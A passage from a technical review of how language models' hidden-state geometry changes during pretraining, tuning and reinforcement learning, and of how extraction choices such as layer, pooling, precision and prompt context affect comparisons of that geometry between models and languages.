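Like the participation ratio, it equals $k$ when $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none. The second measure, $\alpha$ReQ, describes how fast the variances fall when sorted from largest to smallest. It is the exponent $\alpha$ in the power law

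$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

so a larger value means that a few directions dominate. With only four directions, the measures compare as follows:

| Decay exponent | Shares of variance | RankMe | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 48%, 24%, 16%, 12% | 3.46 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 70%, 18%, 8%, 4% | 2.43 | 1.88 |

RankMe is never lower than the participation ratio, because squaring the shares gives weak directions less weight.

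Li and colleagues call a spectrum with a few dominant directions anisotropic, which is not the same as having a high mean cosine. Their measures, RankMe and $\alpha$ReQ, also don't depend on which vector belongs to which passage, so swapping the states of two passages would change an RDM but would not change either measure.

### Three phases of pretraining

RankMe collapses in the first phase, while the learning rate is still rising. At step 1,000, OLMo-2 7B produced repetitive text that had little to do with its prompt. RankMe then grows two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call the "entropy-seeking" phase. In the "compression-seeking" phase, it falls again and the decay exponent rises. They found this sequence at different depths, on several datasets and in Pythia models below 1 billion parameters. OLMo-2 7B expanded and contracted further late in its run, so models trained on trillions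 of tokens may go through more than three phases.

Two later studies of Pythia support the main pattern. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) tracked Pythia-1.4B with a different measure of dimension, which dropped sharply, recovered and fell again late in training. It discarded the first 16 tokens of each document and any token whose vector was more than eight times the median length, so a few outlier tokens are unlikely to explain the pattern.

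*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) also found that RankMe rises and then falls. It doesn't describe an initial collapse, but the collapse is short enough that widely spaced checkpoints could miss it. Unlike RankMe, IsoScore and the leading direction's share of variance moved steadily towards their final values, with most of the change in the first quarter of training.

This is possible because IsoScore, like the participation ratio, depends mostly on the strongest directions. If one direction has 50% of the variance and 100 others share the rest equally, RankMe is 20.0 and the participation ratio is 4.0. If the first direction's share falls to 40% and only 20 others share the rest, RankMe drops to 11.8 while the participation ratio rises to 5.6. The later rise and fall of RankMe in Pythia probably comes mainly from the many weak directions.

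### What the phases have to do with ability

Li and colleagues compared the Pythia models' probabilities with those of a model that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training data. Agreement rose during the expansion, peaked near its end and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the contraction, while accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases. Li and colleagues suggest that models first learn short phrases and later learn to use longer contexts.

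Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with RankMe, at −0.64 to −0.89 in five Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo-2 1B. The reported p-values are very small, but they were calculated as if the checkpoints of one run were independent (about 20 per Pythia model, judging by the p-values). Any two quantities that drift during training will correlate across checkpoints. The sign also depends on which checkpoints are included, since accuracy and RankMe both rise during the expansion.

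Another of their experiments makes it unlikely that concentrating variance causes the improvement in accuracy. Pythia-1B scored 83.8% on SciQ. It scored 84.9% with its ten strongest directions removed and 22.5% with only those ten kept, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. OLMo-2 7B scored 97.0%, and the same two changes lowered its score to 96.6% and 15.5%, respectively. The directions that gain most of the variance during the contraction therefore contribute little to SciQ accuracy in the finished models.

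*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that effective rank depends strongly on batch size and weight decay (which keeps weights small). It also found that none of the geometric measures it tested reliably predicted performance on later tasks.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues studied a small linear model trained by gradient descent to predict classes. It went through all three phases when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since word frequencies are very uneven and a vocabulary is far larger than a model's width. The contraction disappeared when they removed either condition or replaced the usual training loss with squared error.

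Part of their explanation is that strong directions grow faster. In the linear model, each singular value of the feature matrix changes at the rate

$$\dot{\sigma}_i = -\eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ measures how far the current errors line up with direction $i$. Growth in proportion to size isn't enough to produce a contraction, however. If $g_i$ were the same for every direction, all the singular values would grow by the same factor and RankMe would stay constant. The errors have to favour the strong directions, which can happen when rare classes reuse directions that common classes have already established.

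### Model size and the late layers

RankMe describes the shape of the cloud of states but doesn't measure whether that shape helps the model predict. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) introduced Subspace PGA to measure this. It tests whether the distances between a layer's states match the directions the output matrix reads more closely than they match random sets of directions of equal size. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the match exceeds the average for the random sets.

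Xu applied it to seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families. The highest scores at intermediate layers were between 9 and 24, so the match was far better than chance. In models with a width of 1,024 or less, the late layers gradually lost this match during training, even though prediction error kept falling. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it. Among the Pythia models, the change occurs between 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Depth probably doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia-410M has 24 layers and Pythia-1B has only 16.

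Xu traced the loss of this match to a few dominant directions that had turned away from those the output matrix uses. Removing them restored the match, so the small models had kept the predictive structure, but the dominant directions had prevented distance-based measures from detecting it. The dividing line is also close to the width of about 1,000 below which Godey and colleagues expected the output step to limit performance.

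This result is provisional because Xu replaced the preprint in November 2026 with a paper on a different question, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. The new paper's main text has no results from training checkpoints and leaves tracking models during training to future work.

### Opposite effects of different kinds of tuning

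For post-training, Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1 8B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. The first was supervised tuning on example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The third, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. RankMe rose steadily through the first two stages and fell steadily through the third.

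Comparing the base model with the final release would measure only the net result of these changes. That result could be a rise, a fall or no difference, depending on how long each stage lasted.

Li and colleagues connect the contraction under RLVR with less varied answers. They drew 512 answers per problem from a mathematics competition and estimated pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $N$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

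$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

A problem solved in 2 of 512 answers has a pass@16 of 6% but a pass@256 of 75%, so rare solutions raise pass@$k$ much more when $k$ is large. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than its DPO starting point at $k = 16$ and worse at $k = 256$. This fits the idea that RLVR makes common solutions more likely and loses some rare ones. But the result comes from one model, and the experiment doesn't show that the change in geometry caused the change in answers.

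The evidence that expansion makes a model less robust is weaker. Li and colleagues tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints fitted held-out conversations from that set better, while error on a second set levelled off or grew slightly. The tuned models' win rate against versions tuned on the second set fell from 14% to 9%. Li and colleagues associate this with the higher RankMe of later checkpoints, but those checkpoints had also trained for longer, and the two explanations can't be separated here.

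### Mid-training and reinforcement learning

Many developers now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and tuning, in which the model trains further on a concentrated mix of data. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) gave several base models about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general text, then applied reinforcement learning. For three models, they compared the stages with linear CKA, using hidden states averaged over tokens for 200 texts each from Wikipedia, the web and a set of mathematics problems.

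| Model | Lowest CKA, base to mid-trained | Lowest CKA, mid-trained to RL | Mathematics problems solved (base, mid-trained, RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 0.63 (mathematics, last layer) | 0.9997 | 16.9%, 75.5%, 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 (web text, layer 29) | 0.9996 | 2.6%, 43.1%, 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 0.41 (mathematics, layer 48) | 0.9993 | 66.6%, 61.6%, 83.0% |

The effect of mid-training depended on the texts tested. In Granite's last layer, CKA was 0.63 for mathematics problems but 0.89 for Wikipedia and web text. Testing only Wikipedia would have made the effect look much smaller.

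Reinforcement learning hardly changed CKA on any of the texts, but it also changed Granite's weights by only 0.03% of their length, almost 600 times less than the 17.5% change during mid-training. The difference in CKA between the two stages may therefore reflect the amount of weight change more than anything particular to reinforcement learning. A short stretch of mid-training that changed the weights equally little would be a useful control.

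Even so, Llama solved 21.5 percentage points more problems after reinforcement learning, with a CKA of at least 0.9996. The formula for CKA shows how much such a score can miss. Suppose one direction carries 90% of the variance between texts and 20 others share the remaining 10% equally. If training replaced the arrangement along all 20 with an unrelated one, CKA would still be

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 20 \times 0.005^2} \approx 0.9994.$$

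Runwal and colleagues don't report the spectra of these states, so it isn't known whether one direction dominates them to this extent. Removing the leading components and recomputing CKA would show whether one does.

Xu's newer paper gives another reason why small distances can matter. In ten base models, Xu shifted the final hidden state by the same distance, either along random directions or along the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. Shifts along the least amplified directions changed the tokens' scores less, counting all tokens equally, but on average changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. The most likely next tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the", tend to differ along these directions. Xu notes that measures such as CKA could miss these differences, but didn't test CKA.

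By the same arithmetic, these results are consistent with the fall in RankMe under RLVR. If training concentrated the remaining 10% of the variance from 20 directions into 5 of them, RankMe would fall by 13%, from 1.87 to 1.63, and CKA would be 0.9991. The two studies also used different models, and one took the final token while the other averaged over tokens.

### Emotion clusters in Llama and Gemma

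*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) reports a much larger reorganisation from tuning, in opposite directions in two model families. Keeman ran base and tuned models on 80 texts with explicit emotion words and 96 vignettes that convey an emotion only through the situation, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched. Both sets covered eight emotions.

The silhouette score measures how tightly texts with the same label cluster. For each text, let $a$ be its average distance to other texts with the same label and $b$ its average distance to texts with the nearest other label. The score is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ over all texts, so 1 means perfectly separate clusters and 0 means no separation. Keeman computed it once with emotions as the labels and once with the type of text (explicit or situational). The last column gives the layer where a classifier best identified the emotion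 in the explicit texts.

| Model | By emotion (base, tuned) | By type of text (base, tuned) | Best classifier layer (base, tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.042, 0.040 | 0.108, 0.129 | 12, 11 of 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.044, 0.091 | 0.117, 0.066 | 18, 32 of 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.089, 0.038 | 0.072, 0.133 | 33, 22 of 42 |

Tuning doubled the emotion score in Llama 8B and more than halved it in Gemma 9B, but it barely affected how well a classifier could identify the emotion in the situational vignettes. The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, went from 0.988 to 0.981 in Llama and from 0.989 to 0.987 in Gemma. Keeman concludes that tuning reorganises information about emotion already present from pretraining, in a way that may differ between model families.

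The choice of layer could explain this more simply. Keeman measured the geometry at the layer where the classifier peaked. If those are the layers in the table, then in both larger pairs the version measured at the deeper layer has the higher emotion score. That is the tuned version for Llama 8B and the base version for Gemma. In Llama 1B, where the two layers are adjacent, the score hardly changes. The classifier scored 1.000 in all four of the larger models, so differences too small to appear in the results determined the layer. Comparing base and tuned versions at the same layers would show whether tuning had any effect of its own.

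Keeman labels the geometry analysis exploratory, and the data are limited. None of the 48 permutation tests for emotion clusters across topics was significant after correction for multiple testing. The paper also gives two different values, 0.011 and 0.001, for how much more similar same-emotion texts are than other texts in base Llama 8B. The tuned model's value, 0.107, is much larger than either, but this difference has the same problem with layers.

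### The same organisation before tuning

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda compared ten tuned and eight base models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, most of them too large to count as small. For each prompt, Guda removed the part of the hidden state that points towards the output vector of the predicted token, then measured the effective dimension of the strongest remaining differences between prompts. Every model had a narrow set of directions with strong differences and a much larger remainder with little variance in any one direction. Since the base models also had this structure, it exists before instruction tuning, and Guda concludes that tuning sharpens it without widening it.

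On 14 questions, each worded 16 ways, the strongest differences averaged 4.87 effective dimensions in the base models and 3.97 in the tuned ones. The gap is less than two standard errors, and part of it comes from the two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI released only in tuned form. Without them, the tuned average is 4.28. Changing the prompts had a much larger effect, with the tuned models averaging 13.6 on open-ended story openings.

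Some effects of tuning may also be effects of longer training. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined the directions in which training changes weights. During alignment, changes to the matrices that control attention were concentrated in the directions where the incoming hidden states vary most. The same pattern appeared late in pretraining and under every training objective they applied to one checkpoint, so a researcher comparing only finished models would have attributed it to alignment.

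### How tuning can change little and still reorganise

Hollowell's scores of 0.99 between base and tuned Gemma 2 models may be consistent with Keeman's seemingly contradictory result for the same family, even though both studies include the 9B pair. Hollowell compared the averages for each emotion, whereas Keeman's silhouette scores also depend on how individual texts scatter around those averages.

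Suppose the scatter around each emotion's average has variance $s^2$, and the averages lie a distance $g$ apart. Two texts about the same emotion then have an average squared distance of $2s^2$, and two about different emotions have $2s^2 + g^2$. With many dimensions, the silhouette score is roughly

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{2s^2 + g^2}}.$$

With $s^2 = 1$ and $g^2 = 0.2$, the clustering score is 0.047. If tuning halved the scatter and left every average in place, the score would rise to 0.087, close to the change in Llama 8B. The RSA score between the averages before and after tuning would be exactly 1, so tuning could nearly double the clustering of individual texts without changing the relations between emotions.

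Measuring at different layers can produce a similar disagreement. The two models in Hollowell's 27B pair differed much more in their last two layers than two-thirds of the way through the network. Li and colleagues took their states from the last layer, which is also where Granite changed most during mid-training. Researchers could test the effect of depth directly by running the same texts through each of Tülu's published stages and comparing the emotion averages, and separately the scatter around them, at every layer.

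## How much the extraction method changes the result

A difference between two models means little unless it is larger than the difference that changing the extraction method makes within one model. The direct test is to measure the same model twice, changing one choice in the method. Jeong did this in April 2026 with the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, alongside the twelve-model comparison. Most of the RSA scores between measurements of the same model were far lower than those between different model families.

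### Reading a passage or writing one

Researchers extract emotion vectors in two main ways. In the reading method, the model processes a finished passage, and the researcher records the model's state at the final token. In the generation method, the model writes a story about the emotion, and the researcher records the model's state partway through the story. Jeong compared four conditions, labelled A to D.

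| Comparison | Conditions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and generation, both 16-bit | A and C | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Two groups of generation settings | B and C | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| Generation with 16-bit and 8-bit weights | C and D | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| 16-bit reading and 8-bit generation | A and D | 0.409 | 0.325 |

More than the method changed between the two runs in the first row, although Jeong describes that row as the clean effect of the method. The reading run used the selected layer (13 in Mistral, 12 in Llama), the final token and vectors centred on the mean of all emotions. The generation run used layer 16, a token halfway through the story, a chat template and vectors measured relative to a neutral average. The scores of 0.091 and 0.355 reflect all these differences together.

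Jeong reports no permutation test for these scores. The generation runs covered 20 emotions, which give 190 distances. Chance scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 if the distances were independent, and about 0.23 in the earlier example where items differ only in remoteness. Mistral's 0.091 is therefore compatible with no relation between the two geometries. Llama's 0.355 probably reflects some agreement, but confirming this would require a permutation test.

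### Eight settings changed together

The scores in the second row are the lowest, and Jeong concludes that details of the generation procedure matter more than the choice between reading and generation. Eight settings differed:

| Setting | Condition C | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Five templates | One |
| Stories per prompt | Ten | One |
| Choice of next token | Always the most likely | Random |
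| Maximum length | 256 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Token recorded | Middle of the story | Last |
| Layer | Middle | Selected by search |
| Chat template | Yes | No |
| Subtracted average | Neutral stories | All emotions |

It is unclear what condition B was, because the paper defines it in two ways and neither fits the results. The main text defines B as the 8-bit generation run from Jeong's earlier study, identical to D. The second and third rows should then match, but they are 0.019 and 0.215 for Mistral. A figure caption instead defines B as a 16-bit run with the earlier study's settings. C also uses those settings at 16 bits, so B and C should then agree almost perfectly. The numbers make sense only if B was a separate run with settings similar to those in the right-hand column of the table.

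The right-hand column implies a single randomly generated story per emotion, of at most 100 tokens. If so, sampling noise could explain much of the result. Even two runs with identical settings might agree poorly, because each emotion's vector would depend on the plot of one story. Jeong did not repeat the run, so there is no noise floor to compare the scores with. The experiment also does not show which of the eight settings matters, as Jeong acknowledges. The scores do establish that the description "generation-based extraction" is too vague to reproduce a geometry from.

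### 16-bit and 8-bit weights

An 8-bit model stores each weight as one of 256 levels, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. For the third row of the first table, Jeong reran the earlier study's program with 16-bit weights and no other change. The new results correlated with the 8-bit results at 0.215 in Mistral and 0.527 in Llama, and Jeong attributes the mismatch to precision.

However, the two runs probably did not use the same texts. Each model wrote its own stories, always choosing the most likely next token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the story then differs. The correlation therefore reflects both the effect of precision on the hidden states and the effect of different stories. Always choosing the most likely token also produces the same story whenever a prompt is repeated. Unless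 the prompts varied in some other way, the fifty stories per emotion were five stories repeated ten times each, so changes to a few of them could affect the correlation considerably.

Hollowell kept the texts fixed and found almost no effect from a milder change in precision. Story vectors from Gemma 2 in bfloat16 and in 32-bit precision had a mean cosine of at least 0.999994 at all three model sizes. Running the models on a newer accelerator had a larger effect, but still only in the fourth decimal of the cosine. Eight-bit weights are much coarser than bfloat16, so these results don't rule out a real effect in Jeong's models. A better test would be to save the stories written by the 16-bit model and have both the 16-bit and 8-bit versions read them.

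The last row of the first table shows that in Mistral, 16-bit reading agrees better with 8-bit generation (0.409) than with 16-bit generation (0.091), even though the 8-bit run differs from it in precision as well as extraction method. Jeong treats this as a warning about comparing studies that differ in several ways. The 0.409 figure would understate the disagreement due to precision, not exaggerate it as Jeong says, because a higher correlation means less disagreement. The 16-bit generation run on Mistral may be unreliable, because it agrees poorly with all three of the other conditions.

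### The earlier claim that generation works better

In the earlier *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong reported that generation separates emotions better than reading. Jeong lists nine models but compares the methods on seven, only two of which are on that list. Jeong measured separation by the mean cosine between the 20 emotion vectors, with lower values counting as better. Generation scored lower in all seven models. The gap was largest in tuned SmolLM2 1.7B (0.357 for generation, 0.665 for reading) and smallest in base Llama 3.2 3B (0.633 and 0.668).

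The mean cosine is a poor measure of separation here, because the vectors start from a neutral average. Suppose all the emotions are a distance $g$ from one another and a distance $r$ from the neutral average. The cosine between any two emotion vectors is then

$$\cos = 1 - \frac{g^2}{2r^2}.$$

The score depends on how far apart the emotions are relative to their distance from neutral. In SmolLM2, the distance between emotions would be 0.82 times the distance to neutral for reading and 1.13 times for generation. A shift in the neutral average alone could produce this difference, which is plausible because the two methods used different neutral texts. For generation, the model wrote neutral stories from templates, and these may be closer to its emotional stories than the three neutral passages used for reading are to the emotional passages.

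The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Jeong tested significance only in SmolLM2, by leaving out one text at a time and recomputing the mean cosine. This gave ten values for generation and three for reading, and the two ranges didn't overlap. The p-value of 0.007 is the smallest the test can give for groups of these sizes ($2/286$). The test assumes independent values, but these come from almost the same texts. The reported effect size of −107.5 has a similar problem, because it is the gap divided by the tiny variation between these overlapping sets. The gap in SmolLM2 is large compared with any plausible sampling error, but the test can't show whether generation or the neutral texts caused it.

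In the later paper, Jeong limits the claim to the settings of the earlier study. The low RSA scores between methods show that the methods arrange the emotions differently, but not which arrangement separates them better. A fairer test would compare the distance between emotions with the scatter among texts about the same emotion, and it needs no neutral average.

### Software libraries and layer numbers

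Switching between TransformerLens and Hugging Face made almost no difference in Jeong's check on Llama 3.2 3B, where the RDMs from the two libraries correlated at 0.99999. The check covered only one layer of one model, but there is little reason to expect a different result elsewhere, since both libraries read the same quantity.

The two libraries agree only after correcting for a difference in numbering. Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with the input embeddings, so number 11 in one library and number 11 in the other come from neighbouring layers.

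Jeong's earlier study measured separation in SmolLM2 at layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, and found mean cosines of 0.960, 0.357, 0.407 and 0.930. The later study selected layer 11 for the same model. SmolLM2 has 24 blocks, so a layer 24 exists only if the earlier study counts the embeddings as layer 0. The later study numbers blocks from zero, as TransformerLens does, so its layer 11 is probably the same state as layer 12 in the earlier one.

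An error of one layer can change the result. Hollowell's two-thirds rule gives 17.33 for Gemma 2 2B, which rounds to layer 17. Hollowell also registered layer 18 as a check. The table shows the correlation between the second principal component of the emotion vectors and human ratings of arousal.

| Models | 2B, layer 17 | 2B, layer 18 | 27B | Rise with size, from layer 17 | Rise with size, from layer 18 |
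|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.499 | 0.656 | 0.668 | 0.168 | 0.012 |
| Tuned | 0.363 | 0.459 | 0.578 | 0.215 | 0.119 |

In the base models, moving up one layer accounts for almost all of the apparent effect of size. In the tuned models, about half of the rise remains after accounting for the layer change. Resampling the rated emotions supports this remaining rise (p = 0.0004), but the rise is below Hollowell's floor of 0.15.

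Moving from layer 17 to 18 would hardly change the RSA result, since the similarity tables in the second half of the 2B models agree at about 0.99. The correlation with arousal is more fragile because it depends on a single component. When Hollowell fitted components to only the 45 rated emotions, the second and third had nearly equal variance, and arousal correlated with the third in all six models. If their variances are also close in the full set, a slight change in the vectors could shift arousal from one component to the other without moving the emotions much. Hollowell recommends averaging over a band of layers. One could also predict the ratings from several components together, so that their order doesn't matter.

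### The text around an item

The sentence a word appears in can change cross-model agreement as much as the choice of model does. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 5,000 nouns from eight tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They put each noun in a fixed question about its meaning, in the instructions for one of two word-association tasks, or in 50 ordinary sentences whose vectors they averaged. They then correlated each model's similarities with the average of the other seven models.

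The mean correlation was 0.79 to 0.80 with the three fixed prompts and 0.57 with ordinary sentences. A fixed prompt gives every noun the same preceding words, so only the noun can produce differences between items. With ordinary sentences, each noun has a different set of sentences, and their topics add further differences. The layers that best matched the models' own choices of related words were at about 30% of depth with the fixed prompts and 72% with ordinary sentences. This gap is much larger than those between the layers Jeong selected for different model families. A claim that a concept is "located" at a certain depth should therefore include the context used.

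Similarity in text length can also be mistaken for similarity in meaning. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* compared solutions to the same problems in eleven programming languages. Their average length ranged from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. Without controlling for length, the paper found that the similarity between a language's solutions and English descriptions of the problems closely followed the language's average length. The absolute correlation peaked at 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. At those layers, ranking the languages by similarity to English would be almost the same as ranking them by length.

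Averaging over tokens is one likely cause, since it raises the cosine between unrelated texts, and more so for longer ones. Centring removes this effect for unrelated texts, but not for related ones. Let $\tau^2$ be the squared length of the component that two texts on the same subject have in common, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of single tokens around it. After centring, the cosine between two averages of $n$ tokens is roughly

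$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 50\tau^2$, this is 0.17 for 10 tokens and 0.50 for 50 tokens. Longer texts look more alike because averaging over more tokens removes more of the noise.

The code study therefore centred its vectors and kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters. The length limit reduced the ratio between the longest and shortest average lengths from 6.1 to 1.6, but it kept only 23% of the Rust programs and left Python programs that were longer than usual and Java programs that were shorter. Character counts are also an imperfect proxy for token counts. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* cites evidence that the same sentence can take 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens in some languages as in English. Two models with different vocabularies can also split the same passage into different numbers of tokens, so using identical texts doesn't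 fully remove the problem.

### Chat templates

A chat template adds special tokens that mark where the user's message and the model's answer begin. Tuned models are trained on these tokens, but many base models are not. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, so it used plain prompts for the base model and formatted prompts for the tuned one. The tuned model used the word "experience" in 35% of its answers to introspective questions and the base model in 15%, but the study notes that this comparison mixes the effects of tuning and the template.

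Matching the wording helps only partly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gave the base and tuned versions of a model the same phrasing but used the template only for the tuned one. The ten strongest early attention heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Some of that gap could come from the template, and some from choosing the heads that were strongest in the tuned model.

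A better design is to run the tuned model both with and without the template, which *As a Language Model* (2026) did in a study of how models refer to themselves. Comparing the base and tuned models on plain text isolates the effect of the change in weights, and comparing the tuned model's two runs isolates the effect of the template. Hollowell used plain text for all six Gemma 2 models, which makes the comparison between versions fair. But people normally use tuned models with the template, and Hollowell's finding that tuning changed little may not hold when the template is used.

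### Token position and pooling

*PoolBench* (2026) defines 19 ways to turn a text's hidden states into one vector, from taking the last token to weighting tokens by the attention they receive. One of them, taking the first token, can't work for RSA if the model processes text from left to right and every text starts with the same marker. The marker's state can't depend on what follows, so every text has the same vector and every distance between texts is zero.

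The effect of choosing among more sensible extraction methods depends on the measurement. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted a direction for sentiment at the last token and used it to classify texts. Scoring the average over all tokens instead raised the classification score by 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, and none of the gains was significant. Taking the highest-scoring token did worse in every case, though the direction had not been fitted for that use.

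Pooling appears to matter more for comparisons of whole geometries than for classifiers. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compared language models with vision models using CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. Averages over generated tokens agreed with the vision models better than any single token did, and averaging more tokens improved the agreement. A classifier needs only one direction that the change of pooling preserves, but an RDM depends on all the variation between texts, including the noise that averaging removes.

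### What a report needs to state

Someone trying to reproduce a comparison between models needs at least the following:

- The exact texts, with their lengths in tokens for each model. Length alone nearly reproduced the ranking of programming languages by similarity to English.
- The prompt or sentence around each item, since changing it moved cross-model agreement from 0.57 to 0.80.
- Whether the model read or wrote the texts. If it wrote them, the report should include the stories and the settings that produced them, because two generation runs on the same model agreed at only 0.02 to 0.03.
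- Whether each model received a chat template, since the base version of Qwen3-1.7B could not use one.
- The token position or pooling method, which affected agreement between language and vision models.
- The average subtracted from the vectors and the texts behind it. A different neutral average can change the apparent separation of emotions without moving them.
- The layer, the rule for choosing it, whether numbering starts at the embeddings or the first block, and the results one layer either side. One layer removed nearly all of the apparent effect of size on arousal in base Gemma 2.
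- The numerical precision and hardware, with precision tested on fixed texts, because Jeong's comparison of 8-bit and 16-bit weights probably also changed the stories.
- The agreement between repeated runs with the same settings but new texts or random seeds. Without it, Jeong's score of 0.019 could reflect either the settings or noise.

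## Whether geometry predicts behaviour, transfer or human judgement

A geometric score is more useful if it predicts something outside the hidden states. Holmström and colleagues tested whether models that represent different languages similarly are also better at transferring a skill learned in English to other languages.

### Four measures of shared multilingual structure

To measure geometry, the researchers ran the study's 21 base models, from five families, on the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages. To measure transfer, they fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks, such as reading comprehension and topic classification, then tested it in up to nine other languages. A model's transfer score is its average result in those languages.

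Two of the four geometric measures use sentence vectors, each the average of the sentence's token vectors. CKA compares how the sentences are arranged in one language with how they are arranged in another. Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC) correlates each coordinate's values for the sentences in one language with its values for their translations, then averages the absolute correlations over all coordinates. The coordinates match because the same model processes both languages.

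The other two measures use 10,000 single tokens per language. Interlingual local overlap (ILO) finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. For language $a$, let $B_a$ be the share of tokens whose neighbours include at least three other languages, and $R_a$ the share of the other nine languages that appear next to any token of $a$. ILO is the average over languages of

$$\frac{2 B_a R_a}{B_a + R_a}.$$

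With so many tokens, $R_a$ is probably close to 1. If so, Qwen3-8B's score of 0.63 means that about 46% of its tokens have such mixed neighbours, compared with about 8% for OPT-6.7B.

The last measure, here called the mixture score, keeps only the principal components that account for 98% of the variance. It fits a normal distribution to each language's tokens in that space and counts the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than that of their own language.

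The table gives results for six of the models, along with two measures of anisotropy: the number of components needed to explain 98% of the variance and the mean cosine similarity between random hidden states.

| Model | ILO | ANC | Mixture score | CKA | Components | Mean cosine | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 3,477 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 20 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
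| XGLM-4.5B | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 1,702 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

### Controls for size and family

Across all 21 models, ILO had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with transfer, while CKA showed no clear association. Holmström and colleagues then controlled for parameter count, left out the OPT family (which was trained mostly on English), and ran a permutation test that shuffled transfer scores only within families.

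| Measure | Correlation with transfer | Controlling for size | Without OPT | p-value within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.014 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Mixture score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.056 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

ILO is the only measure that passes every test, but one test controls for size and another for family, and none controls for both. Within BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, ILO ranks the models in the same order as their parameter counts. The two rankings differ only in XGLM, where the largest model has the lowest ILO. In the published scores for XGLM, transfer has a correlation of 0.90 with size and −0.10 with ILO. Five models are too few to be conclusive, but size could explain the p-value of 0.014.

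General ability is another possible explanation, since a better model will score higher in every language whether or not it shares structure between them. As a rough check, in the published results for the reading comprehension task, ILO has a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy in English and 0.87 with average accuracy in the other nine languages. Controlling for English accuracy lowers the second correlation to 0.77, so general ability accounts for only part of the association.

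The best evidence that ILO predicts transfer comes from comparing languages within one model, which holds model size and family constant. Holmström and colleagues correlated each language's ILO with its transfer results, and the correlation was positive in 20 of the 21 models, with a median of 0.68. Shared vocabulary between English and the other language explained little of this correlation. The amount of training text in each language might explain more, but developers have published detailed proportions only for BLOOM.

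CKA does better on this test too. The CKA between a language and English had a median correlation of 0.47 with transfer to that language. So CKA is somewhat useful for ranking languages within a model, even though it fails to rank the models themselves.

### How a few directions mislead the other measures

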